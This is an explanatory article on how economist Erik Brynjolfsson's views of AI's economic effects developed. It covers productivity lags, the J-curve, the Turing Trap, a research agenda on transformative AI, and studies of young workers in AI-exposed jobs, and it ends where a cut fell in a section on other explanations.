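# Erik Brynjolfsson and the economics of transformative AI: how his position developed

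## His earlier view: large gains that arrive slowly, 2011–2023

Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford, where he directs the Digital Economy Lab. He describes his field as the effects of information technology on business strategy, productivity and intangible assets, and he has worked on it since his doctorate at MIT. Since 2024 he has also organised research on transformative AI, which is AI that causes an economic transition at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in much less time.

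For more than a decade before that, Brynjolfsson held that digital technology would bring very large gains, but that they would take a long time to show up in the statistics. Judging how far he later changed his mind requires treating size and timing separately, because he was optimistic about the size of the gains all along.

### The basic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more machines, or because workers and machines produce more with the same inputs. Total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to isolate the second cause by comparing output with all measured inputs, both labour and capital. Economists calculate TFP growth as a residual, the output growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital. So if statisticians overlook an input or an output, the error shows up in measured TFP growth.

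A general-purpose technology is one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam is the usual example. The first steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. Later ones drove factories and railways, and running railways to a schedule required standard time.

Intangible capital means lasting assets without physical form. *Understanding and Addressing the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020) lists corporate culture, workforce training, business processes and branding. A firm that spends a year redesigning how its staff work has acquired a lasting asset, but its accountants mostly don't record it the way they would record a machine.

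### The Second Machine Age and the stagnation thesis

Brynjolfsson traces his interest partly to a graduate school exercise. Ernie Berndt, a teacher at MIT, asked him to plot the computing power the economy was buying, and he got exponential curves in industry after industry. He told the story in *The Turing Trap* (2022), a public Brookings Institution conversation with the economist Anton Korinek.

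He brought this optimism to general readers in two books with Andrew McAfee, *Race Against the Machine* (2011) and *The Second Machine Age* (2014). According to Annie Lowrey's profile of him for The Atlantic, which ran in Czech in Respekt as *Muž, který předpověděl příchod AI, si s vámi chce promluvit o budoucnosti* (2026), he and McAfee argued that the digital revolution was only beginning. They expected self-driving cars and hyperintelligent computers to soon look like a prelude to bigger advances, productivity growth to speed up, and living standards to rise.

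The two men were more guarded about jobs. They distinguished racing against machines, where one side wins, from racing with them, which makes workers more capable. *The Second Machine Age* also distinguished the "bounty" of digital technology from its "spread", the widening gaps in income and wealth. Both men expected abundance with many losers, and neither expected work to end soon.

The opposing camp thought the abundance was over. Tyler Cowen argued that the economy had reached a technological plateau and that, apart from the internet, material life differed little from life in 1953. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University considered the computer-driven boom of 1995 to 2004 a one-off. He thought electricity and indoor plumbing could arrive only once, and that growth had returned to its modest norm. The growth figures supported Cowen and Gordon when *The Second Machine Age* came out, and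 Brynjolfsson later made a bet with Gordon about future growth.

### Four explanations for weak productivity

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, a chapter first circulated in 2017, accepted that productivity growth had slowed. American labour productivity had grown by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, and growth had also slowed in 28 of the 29 other OECD countries with data. Yet AI had improved sharply over much of the same period, with error rates in labelling photographs falling from over 30% in 2010 to under 5% in 2016, roughly the human level. This was the same puzzle Robert Solow had described in 1987, when he complained that he could see computers everywhere but in the productivity statistics.

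The three economists weighed four explanations.

The *false hopes* explanation is that the technology is just less useful than its fans think. For sixty years, people had predicted that fusion power was twenty years away, and AI had its own history of missed predictions. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors accepted that this explanation could be right, but thought it was too early to dismiss the optimists.

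*Mismeasurement.* The slowdown appears to be real, even though the free online services people use for hours a day hardly register in GDP. Statisticians also missed much of the value of antibiotics and television, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the missing share had grown a lot. Several studies using different methods found that it had not grown nearly enough.

A few firms might capture the benefits of AI while others waste resources trying to join them or keep up. Two of the most profitable uses of AI at the time, targeted advertising and automated trading, were partly zero-sum, and the gap between leading and average firms had widened. But uneven distribution doesn't by itself eliminate the gains, and nobody had shown enough waste to offset them.

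Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson preferred to explain the puzzle by implementation lags. A general-purpose technology pays off only after firms have installed enough of it and have invented the new processes, skills and business models that go with it. They favored this explanation partly because it meant investors could be right about the technology's potential while productivity statistics, which cover past years, still showed little growth.

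They pointed to earlier technologies that had also taken decades to spread. At least half of American manufacturing plants still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to the type of alternating current that made it practical. The biggest benefits came later still, once managers replaced a factory's central power source with a separate motor for each machine, which let them arrange the floor around the flow of work. Online shopping was a more recent example. It made up 0.2% of American retail sales in 1999 and was only approaching 10% two decades later.

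The case rested on data as well as analogy. In 2003 Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt had found that the productivity benefits of firms' computer investments grew as they measured over longer periods, peaking at about seven years. He had therefore documented the lags long before 2017, and didn't invent them then to rescue the forecast of 2014.

If slow growth were the new normal, as Gordon argued, one decade's growth should help predict the next decade's. In American data since 1948 it barely does. Labour productivity growth over the previous ten years explains about 1% of the variation in growth over the following ten. This removes a reason for pessimism without supplying one for optimism. The lag explanation predicts years of weak growth before a boom, but a technology that never led to a boom would produce the same weak growth. In the 2020 brief, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that claims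 about the eventual payoff of early-stage ideas are hard to falsify until the decades have passed.

### How large the gains would be

The 2017 paper has two back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they are surprisingly undramatic.

About 3.5 million Americans drove vehicles for a living in private industry in 2016. If driverless vehicles cut the number needed to 1.5 million, private employers outside farming would need 120 million workers to produce what had taken 122 million. Labour productivity would rise by 1.7% (122/120 = 1.017), or 0.17% a year if spread over ten years.

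Call centres employed about 2.2 million people. If AI reduced that number by 60%, labour productivity would rise by about 1%, or 0.1% a year over a decade.

Two of the most discussed applications of AI would together add about 0.27 percentage points a year to productivity growth if both succeeded on a large scale. That would have raised the growth rate of 2005 to 2016 from 1.3% to a little under 1.6%. These estimates leave out other changes that cheap driverless transport might make possible, such as fewer parked cars and a different kind of retail. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the gains from AI as a general-purpose technology would be "much larger", but they didn't estimate how much larger. The estimates they did make show that automating existing jobs one occupation at a time raises national productivity slowly.

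### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors argued that lags delay the gains, and that measured productivity can fall before it rises. They sketched this second idea, the "productivity J-curve", in 2017, and an analogy from the economist Larry Summers suggested the name. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents the full model.

In a hypothetical firm, 100 hours of work produce 100 units of output. The firm adopts a new technology and moves 10 of those hours to redesigning how people work, so output falls to 90. Once the redesign is finished, all 100 hours go back to production and output rises to 115. The redesign is assumed to be worth the 10 units of output the firm gave up for it.

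| Phase | Measured output | Output counting the redesign | Measured output per hour | Output per hour counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Redesign | 90 | 100 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 115 | 115 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

A statistician who counts only the units sees productivity fall by 10% and then rise by 28%, when it actually held steady and then rose by 15%. The early fall appears because the count leaves out a valuable asset the firm was also producing.

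Measured TFP has a further error in the later phase because statisticians leave out an input. The redesigned process is now capital that helps produce the 115 units, but no one records it as capital. Statisticians therefore attribute its whole contribution to greater efficiency, although some of it is the return on an earlier investment.

The algebra has the same two parts. In standard growth accounting, output Y comes from measured capital K and labour L, and TFP growth is

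g(TFP) = g(Y) − (capital's share of output) × g(K) − (labour's share of output) × g(L)

where g stands for a growth rate. Now add a hidden stock of intangible capital, U, and new hidden investment in it, I. The 2017 paper gives the error as

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (return on U as a share of output) × g(U) − (value of I as a share of output) × g(I)

While firms are rapidly increasing their hidden investment, the second term is larger and measured growth is too low. As they reduce that investment, g(I) turns negative and measured growth is too high. Once neither the stock nor the investment is growing, the error is zero. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a letter J.

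Driverless cars were in the dip when the three economists wrote. Companies had invested about $80 billion in them from 2014 to 2017 and had sold the public almost nothing. The economists estimated that this spending would have lowered measured American labour productivity by about 0.1% a year if it had all gone to labour.

*The Productivity J-Curve* uses stock market values to estimate intangible assets that no one records. When a firm's market value rises by more than its visible investment, the paper takes this as evidence that the firm has also built intangible assets. Total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level after counting intangibles tied to research, software and computer hardware. The journal version gives the same figure for software and hardware. The method relies on investors valuing firms correctly, so a bubble in technology shares would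 look like a surge in intangible capital.

The 15.9% figure concerns the level of productivity, so it does not solve the puzzle, which was about growth. Official TFP growth averaged 1.63% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 0.40% after 2005. Counting intangibles raises those rates to 2.20% and 0.71%, but it also widens the drop between them from 1.23 percentage points to 1.49. The 2020 brief acknowledges this. Software and hardware also had J-curves, but these could not account for the slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI's effect on the figures was small, though growing, so before 2020 the AI J-curve was mostly a prediction.

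### The Turing Trap

All of this work concerned how large the gains would be and when they would arrive. In spring 2022 Brynjolfsson published "The Turing Trap", an essay in the journal *Dædalus* about who gets the money.

The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal that a machine counts as intelligent if people cannot tell it from a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson told Korinek that as a teenager he had thought this was a really good test, but that he had since "completely changed". He now thought it was a bad test of intelligence, since a magician who appears to levitate a woman hasn't solved gravity. He was not describing a change in his view of how soon AI would transform the economy.

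He objected on economic grounds to engineers making imitation of humans their goal. A machine that closely copies a worker makes the worker unnecessary and pushes wages down, and the wealth it creates goes mainly to its owner. This is automation, the use of AI to do a task in place of a person. Augmentation, the use of AI to let people do more or new things, makes labour more valuable and spreads the wealth. He also thought augmentation had more upside. Automating the making of clay pots would make them very cheap, but most of the rise in living standards has come from things that didn't exist before.

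Brynjolfsson's argument centres on bargaining power. Workers who are essential to production can strike or leave for another job, so they get a share of the gains. People whom nobody needs may still receive a basic income, but they depend on the generosity of those who fund it, and he did not think history showed that such generosity was reliable. He blamed the drift towards AI that imitates humans on incentives, including an American tax code that taxes labour more heavily than capital, and wanted, at a minimum, to tax the two equally. He said he would still like to see a lot of automation for dirty and dangerous tasks.

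Korinek objected that automating some steps of a process makes the remaining human steps more valuable, but automating all of them leaves nothing for people to do. He argued that if the abilities of the human brain are finite, steady progress will lead from the first stage to the second, so the trap may be unavoidable in the long run. Brynjolfsson largely agreed. He granted that substitutes and complements are tricky to tell apart, because a substitute at one level of a system can be a complement at another. He expected people to stay indispensable for "a few decades", and said that society would eventually need institutions to protect their political and bargaining power when they no longer were. He did not see this as the challenge of 2022 or even of 2030. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had recently suggested to him over dinner that machines might do most of what humans can do by 2029, but Brynjolfsson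 guessed that it would take somewhat longer.

Augmentation was therefore advice for a period, and its value depended on how long the period lasted.

### The 2023 forecast

ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after that conversation. The following September, Brynjolfsson told Fortune's Geoff Colvin that he expected "about a doubling of productivity growth in the coming decade" (Colvin 2023, *A top economist who studies AI says it will double productivity*).

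The headline misstates this. Colvin put American labour productivity growth at about 1.5% a year since 2005, so doubling that rate would mean about 3% a year. Output per hour would then rise by 34% over ten years, compared with 16% at the old rate. Productivity itself would have to grow by more than 7% a year to double in a decade.

On jobs, he expected "a lot of disruption and change, but not mass unemployment". He based this on a study of the tasks within occupations, in which he and his colleagues found no occupation that the technology could take over entirely. Radiologists, for instance, do about 27 tasks. A machine may read a scan better than they do, but it is a poor choice for explaining the result to a patient.

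The forecast required about 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year, more than five times the combined gain from driverless vehicles and call centres in the 2017 calculations. The rest would have to come from AI spreading through the whole economy, a process he had spent years describing as slow. He still told Colvin that general-purpose technologies often take a decade or more to produce significant gains, but added, "This time it's definitely happening faster." The 3% a year he forecast was still close to the 2.8% of 1995 to 2004, so in 2023 he was predicting something like a second computer boom, with a shorter delay than the first.

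## The research programme on transformative AI, 2024–2025

In 2023 Brynjolfsson was estimating how much AI would add to growth. Six months after he forecast that boom, he was asking what would happen to growth, wages and power if machines could do nearly everything people do. In March 2024 researchers met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, for a workshop on the economics of transformative AI. By late that year he had drafted a research agenda on the question, *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024), with Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto.

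In September 2025 they published a revised version, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. They also held an NBER conference at Stanford that month. They edited a volume of sixteen papers from the conference, with comments by other economists, for the University of Chicago Press.

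NBER dates the volume to 2025 on its page for *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), but lists it as forthcoming in 2026 on its page for *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025). The 2026 date is more plausible, since the authors presented their papers only in September 2025. The agenda appeared in the November 2026 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab dates the article to 21 October.

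Brynjolfsson also co-edited the second volume of *The Digitalist Papers*, a collection of 21 essays on the same subject published in December 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

### A question that starts with "if"

Brynjolfsson opened the Stanford conference by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief", assume that transformative AI existed, and work out what followed for their own fields. One description he gave of it was a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei meant millions of systems at or above the level of the world's brightest people in nearly every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human. In their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek call this a "non-zero probability scenario".

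A study of this kind is conditional on such AI arriving. Two economists might put the chance of that happening by 2035 at 5% and 80%, yet both can agree that wages would fall if it did. A forecast also needs a probability and a date, and the conference assignment required neither. The word "non-zero" commits the editors to very little, since it covers even a chance of one in a hundred.

In practice the editors go further, opening their introduction by saying that the world is on the threshold of perhaps the most consequential economic transformation since the Industrial Revolution. It's fair to infer from the programme that Brynjolfsson took the scenario seriously enough to reorganise his research around it, but the chapters' results shouldn't be read as his predictions.

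### Why they thought it was urgent

The 2024 draft cites growing spending on computing as one reason for urgency. OpenAI expected to spend $5.4 billion on computing in 2024, and that amount was projected to rise more than sevenfold by 2029. AI had also begun to help with its own development through coding and chip design.

One question on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from a large community of forecasters, is when a general AI system will outperform most humans on a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks. In 2020 the median answer was 2062. By 2022 it was 2042, and by late 2024 it was 2032, with a quarter of the forecasts falling in 2027 or earlier. These forecasts are opinions and could move back, but they show how fast informed expectations shifted in the period when Brynjolfsson changed his research subject.

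The third reason is that Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected social change to come slowly at first and then suddenly, so anyone who waited for clear evidence might start too late to prevent the harm. In his earlier work, long lags delayed the gains from new technology but also gave governments and workers decades to adjust.

### What would count as transformative

The draft's main definition, which compares transformative AI with the Industrial Revolution, comes from Holden Karnofsky, who proposed it in 2016 at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined transformative AI by its results, whereas "artificial general intelligence" describes what a machine can do. A machine could be very capable without changing the economy much.

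Karnofsky's definition is hard to apply during the transition, so others have proposed thresholds. The investor Vinod Khosla suggested AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors objected that the tasks people do change as technology does. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did for work in 1800, and people found other work. A more demanding threshold is the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do anything a person working from home can do.

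Another threshold uses output, and requires growth of at least 30% a year. The time an economy takes to double is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate)

In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for the past 150 years, so growth of 30% a year would have no precedent. At that rate, output would double in about 2.6 years instead of 35 and be nearly 14 times larger after ten.

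The 2025 agenda sets a much lower threshold for transformative AI. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it defines the term as AI that raises TFP growth to at least three to five times its historical average. The growth rate this requires depends heavily on which average one uses. It is 4.9% to 8.2% a year based on the official American rate for 1995 to 2004 (1.63%), but only 1.2% to 2.0% based on the rate since 2005 (about 0.40%).

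Brynjolfsson's 2023 forecast of 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year shows why the choice of baseline matters. If all of that came from TFP, TFP growth would rise from 0.40% to 1.9%, almost five times the recent rate, and something like a second computer boom would count as transformative. But 1.9% is less than a fifth higher than the rate from 1995 to 2004. The definition therefore makes sense only with a long historical average. Even then, the J-curve implies that official figures could stay below the threshold for some years after the economy had crossed it.

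The draft proposes tracking many indicators together. Some measure what goes into AI, such as computing power, energy and researchers' pay. Others measure how easily machines can replace people in particular jobs, or workers' share of national income. The list includes interest rates because they may reflect how much growth investors expect. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors wanted a public dashboard of these figures, extending work by the economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus had looked for signs that computing was replacing labour fast enough to set off explosive growth, and largely hadn't found them.

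### When labour stops limiting growth

Brynjolfsson and colleagues group their questions under nine "Grand Challenges": economic growth, innovation, income distribution, decision-making power, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength for political ends), information flows, safety risks, human well-being, and the dynamics of the transition.

Most of Brynjolfsson's older theory went into the last of these, the transition. In the 2024 draft, the transition was a concern across the other topics but had no numbered questions of its own. The 2025 version has two questions on it, as himaginary (2025) shows in *転換的なAIの経済学のための研究計画*, a Japanese summary that reproduces all 21 questions. One is how a mismatch in speed between AI and the things that must accompany it will affect its spread, and how to keep adjustment costs down. Brynjolfsson had been studying a very similar question since the 1990s.

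The growth challenge in the new agenda departs further from his earlier work because it concerns what happens if labour is no longer the scarce input. In his 2017 calculation for driverless vehicles, private employers still needed 120 million people, so labour remained scarce.

A textbook production function shows the difference. Let output Y depend on ordinary capital K, human workers L, and machines M that can do anything a worker can:

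Y = A × K^(1/3) × (L + M)^(2/3)

A stands for the level of technology. If there are no such machines, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, because the same number of workers must operate twice as much equipment. Each further round of investment adds less. If M is much larger than L, investing can double both K and M, which doubles output. A shortage of workers no longer limits the gains from investment, and the more an economy produces, the more machines it can build. This is why standard models predict much faster growth as machines approach perfect substitutes for labour.

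The prediction assumes that M can perfectly replace L in every task. If some necessary tasks still require a person, a slow experiment or a scarce mineral, those tasks will limit output. The draft lists energy, computing power and raw materials as possible new constraints.

### How much a bottleneck can hold back

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, models research and development as a set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. He combines the tasks using a kind of average in which the weakest count most. For the typical scientific field, he favours something close to the harmonic mean.

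If two equally important tasks each have a productivity of 1, the harmonic mean of their productivities is 1. If one task becomes infinitely productive, the mean rises only to 2, because the other task still takes as long as before.

Suppose machines account for a third of research spending, as non-labour inputs roughly do in the United States. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they perform, and people kept a fraction ρ of the tasks they do today, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of

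1 / (ρ × 2/3)²

| What AI achieves | Rate of progress compared with today |
|---|---|
| Infinite productivity at half of current machine tasks | 1.44 times |
| Infinite productivity at all current machine tasks | 2.25 times |
| The same, and it takes over 25% of human research tasks | 4 times |
| The same, and it takes over 90% of human research tasks | 225 times |

In Jones's model, automating more tasks matters far more than making AI more intelligent. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold rise in the rate of progress, a target the volume's editors also suggested to him. Under the model's assumptions, AI can't reach that target without taking over about half of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. The agenda's threshold is a three- to fivefold rise, which by the same formula requires automating only 13% to 33% of those tasks, so how far away transformative AI appears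 depends largely on the definition.

Jones's numerical estimates are less certain than his reasoning. He takes the strength of the bottlenecks from a study of hundreds of research fields, but that study measured differences between people, and he extends the result to machines. He also holds research budgets and prices fixed, though an economy that AI was making much richer could spend more on research. But ideas may get harder to find as a field advances, which would make the long-run gain smaller than the initial jump. He expects results to differ widely by field because pure mathematics and software are almost all thinking, while drug development and particle physics depend on experiments.

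Bottlenecks, like the implementation lags in Brynjolfsson's earlier theory, explain why a powerful technology might do little at first. A lag ends once firms have reorganised, but a bottleneck can last for as long as a task cannot be automated. Once it is automated, progress may speed up abruptly. Charles Jones makes a similar argument about "weak links" in the whole economy. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but their productivity has grown by far less.

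### Wages and income

If machines are close substitutes for people, the substitution that could make growth fast could also lower wages. Suppose software can do an hour of bookkeeping for $5. No employer will pay a bookkeeper more than $5 for the same work, and that limit falls if computing gets cheaper. In the past, a displaced bookkeeper could move to work that machines couldn't do. If machines can do all work, wages in every occupation have such a limit.

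When Korinek raised this problem in 2022, Brynjolfsson placed it decades away. In the agenda it is a central topic of research.

In his chapter in the volume, Pascual Restrepo finds that wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and that labour's share of national income approaches zero even if people keep some economic role. A falling share doesn't have to mean falling pay. If labour's share dropped from 60% to 6% while output rose tenfold, workers would earn as much in total as before, but owners of capital would have far more and workers would have lost most of their bargaining power.

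The 2024 draft leaves open which jobs would survive. Some might last only through the transition, while others might remain because customers want a human to do them. The draft also notes that in many countries pensions, health cover and unemployment insurance depend on having had a job. In their chapter on public finance, Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider an economy with little labour income left to tax. They examine shifting first to taxes on consumption and later to taxes on autonomous AI systems.

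### Hayek's argument and the size of firms

Brynjolfsson's own chapter, written with the economist Zoë Hitzig, is about who makes decisions. It starts from Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Hayek argued, against some socialist economists of the time, that a planning board could never have enough information to run an economy efficiently. A shopkeeper knows which customers are loyal and which lorry is half empty today, and she couldn't write down much of this knowledge. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions.

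Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask what happens to this argument if AI can extract the knowledge and send it to headquarters. Their model has a head office and two local managers, for example of two cafés. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so each party's effort depends on what it could earn if the others left. Those earnings depend on who owns the cafés.

The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over every order in which the three could join. In three of the six orders, a manager joins before head office and contributes only what she can produce alone. In one, she joins after head office but before the other manager. In the other two, she joins last, and ownership makes no difference.

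Let v be what her extra effort adds when she works with head office and one café. Let α be the fraction of v she could achieve alone in a café she owned, and λ the factor by which coordinating both cafés raises v. The parts of her incentive that depend on ownership are

if head office owns the cafés: λv/6

if the managers own them: v/6 + αv/2

Central ownership gives the stronger incentive when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. If a manager could achieve a fifth of v alone, coordination would have to raise the value of her effort by more than 60%. Head office always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so this condition is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be more efficient.

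Now suppose a café is worthless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. Owning both cafés no longer helps head office, since it can't use either without that café's manager. Taking a café away from its manager only weakens her incentive to learn what the neighbourhood likes. Local ownership is therefore better, as Hayek argued. But if AI can turn the knowledge into data, the knowledge becomes "alienable", meaning its holder can transfer it. Head office can then own the café and the knowledge together, and the comparison of λ with 1 + 3α applies again.

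Transferable knowledge is still no use to an office that can't process it. For N cafés, of which head office can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If head office can handle only 20 of 100 cafés and α is one fifth, λ would have to exceed about 6. If AI lets head office handle all 100, that threshold falls to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their evidence comes from ordinary information technology. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store stocked. In American retail, the four largest firms' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.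 These cases fit the theory, though retail concentration has many causes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI would do.

They expect political power to follow. Large firms can lobby more effectively, and firms whose AI systems filter the news can influence what voters see. People who expect to have little say at work may also invest less in education, which could weaken democracy over time. Brynjolfsson had already worried about bargaining power in "The Turing Trap", where workers lost it because machines did their jobs. In the model, a manager can lose it while still employed, because the company no longer needs the knowledge that only she had.

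The chapter gives several limits to its argument. AI may handle rare cases badly, a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and laws may require a human to decide. People may also prefer a human judge. Local decisions may work better in turbulent times, so centralisation needn't rise steadily. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer the objection that humans will keep lasting advantages partly by saying that it conflicts with the volume's premise. That is a legitimate answer within a conditional study, but it doesn't help readers judge whether the premise will come true.

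Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto, who commented on the chapter, thinks AI could just as well lead to decentralisation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decentralization* he points out that a café chain's head office has tacit knowledge too, about marketing and supply chains, while its local managers often follow a manual. If AI makes head office's knowledge transferable, a café owner may not need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but think central control will still prevail where coordination matters a lot. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of one firm can support conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

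Much of the disagreement stems from an assumption about ownership. In the chapter's model, the extra gains from coordination strengthen incentives only when head office owns the assets. Goldfarb's counterexample is Shopify, which provides payments and logistics to sellers who own their businesses and make their own decisions. If AI makes such coordination cheap, and many competing firms offer it, the gains no longer require a central owner.

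## What his studies of jobs and productivity found, 2023–2026

While Brynjolfsson was organising research on machines that might do nearly all work, he was also measuring the effects of existing ones, beginning with a single company.

### One company's support agents

*Generative AI at Work*, which Brynjolfsson wrote with Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, came out as a working paper in 2023 and in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. It is about an AI assistant that a company introduced to customer-support agents in stages, so some agents had it while others were still waiting. Comparing the two groups separates the tool's effect from anything that affected all agents at once, such as a bad software release that made every call harder.

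Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports that the sample was 5,179 agents and that newer and less-skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled gained little. Novices improved by as much as 34%. Brynjolfsson called such results "the biggest gains I've ever seen" in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025).

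Even a reliable result from one company is weak evidence about the economy as a whole. The 2.2 million call-centre workers in his 2017 calculations made up less than 2% of private employment outside farming. If all of them became 14% more productive, employers could handle the same calls with about 270,000 fewer people, and national labour productivity would rise once, by about 0.2%.

Other companies may not get the same gain either. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI improved agents' conversations with customers but not how well the agents resolved the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents.

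The rollout also couldn't show how many agents the company would hire next. Cheaper support might lead customers to use more of it, or the company might need fewer agents. A tool that gives beginners much of an expert's skill helps those who already have jobs, but it may also reduce how many beginners a company needs.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for the workers whom AI might affect first. They used payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. Household surveys are too small to track groups such as software developers aged 22 to 25 every month. The ADP sample follows a fixed set of firms month by month and, in its latest version, covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees.

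Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured AI exposure mainly with ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 judge the tasks in each occupation. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if that would need extra software built around the model. Brynjolfsson's team sorted occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and stock clerks are in the second least exposed.

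A simple comparison of these groups could mislead. If banks employ many young people in exposed jobs and banks have a bad year, AI would appear to be the culprit. The 2025 paper therefore compared groups within the same firm. For each age group, the model is

log(expected employment in firm f, exposure group q, month t) = a(f,t) + b(f,q) + c(q,t)

The first term accounts for changes that affect the whole firm in a given month, and the second accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs. The third measures the change that remains in each exposure group. A bank's cuts to young staff therefore affect the third term if they fall only on exposed jobs, but not if they are 10% across all jobs.

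By this measure, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to those in the least exposed since generative AI came into wide use. More experienced workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

The paper also tested the distinction between automation and augmentation that is central to "The Turing Trap". The AI company Anthropic publishes an index that classifies conversations with its chatbot, Claude, as automation, where the user hands over a task, or augmentation, where the user works on it with the chatbot. In the latest version of the analysis, an occupation one standard deviation higher in automation had about 10% lower employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was about 4% for workers aged 26 to 30 and under 1% for those over 40.

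The evidence on augmentation is weaker. More augmentation was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40, but with no clear difference among young workers. The index also covers only how people use one company's chatbot for existing tasks. Brynjolfsson mainly hoped that augmentation would lead people to do new things, which the index mostly misses.

### The revision of August 2026

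A year later, the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reported a new headline figure. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with their employment in the other three fifths. It had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while their employment in the other occupations had grown by about 10% (0.89/1.10 = 0.81).

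It's tempting to read this as an increase from 13% to 19%, but the two figures measure different things.

| Measure | Data up to | Young workers' shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Within-firm model | July 2025 | 13% |
| Within-firm model | September 2025 | 16% |
| Kept-pace comparison | July 2025 | 15% |
| Kept-pace comparison | June 2026 | 19% |

The like-for-like increase is from 15% to 19%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the newer measure because it requires no modelling choices, but unlike the 2025 model, it does not control for firm-level shocks. The within-firm method, which produced the paper's best-known number, is the less stable of the two. After they improved how they matched job titles to occupations, its estimates still mostly pointed in the same direction but became more sensitive to modelling choices.

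There was no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment has little effect on the total.

Employers adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did for their peers. Base pay hardly diverged, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

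Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A new graduate has mostly codified knowledge. In their data, entry-level jobs grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, but the pattern is not statistically significant after controlling for how many workers in each occupation have degrees.

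The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* updates the data every month. As of its July 2026 release, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had shrunk since November 2022 by 4.5% a year for women aged 22 to 25 and by 2.5% a year for men of that age. These are yearly rates for single groups, so they aren't comparable to the 19% gap, which is a difference between two groups over the whole period. Over the latest year, young women's employment also fell by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, so AI exposure can't be the only reason their employment is falling.

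### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

Any of three other developments could have produced a similar decline. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work, which is common in exposed occupations, may make employers less willing to train beginners.

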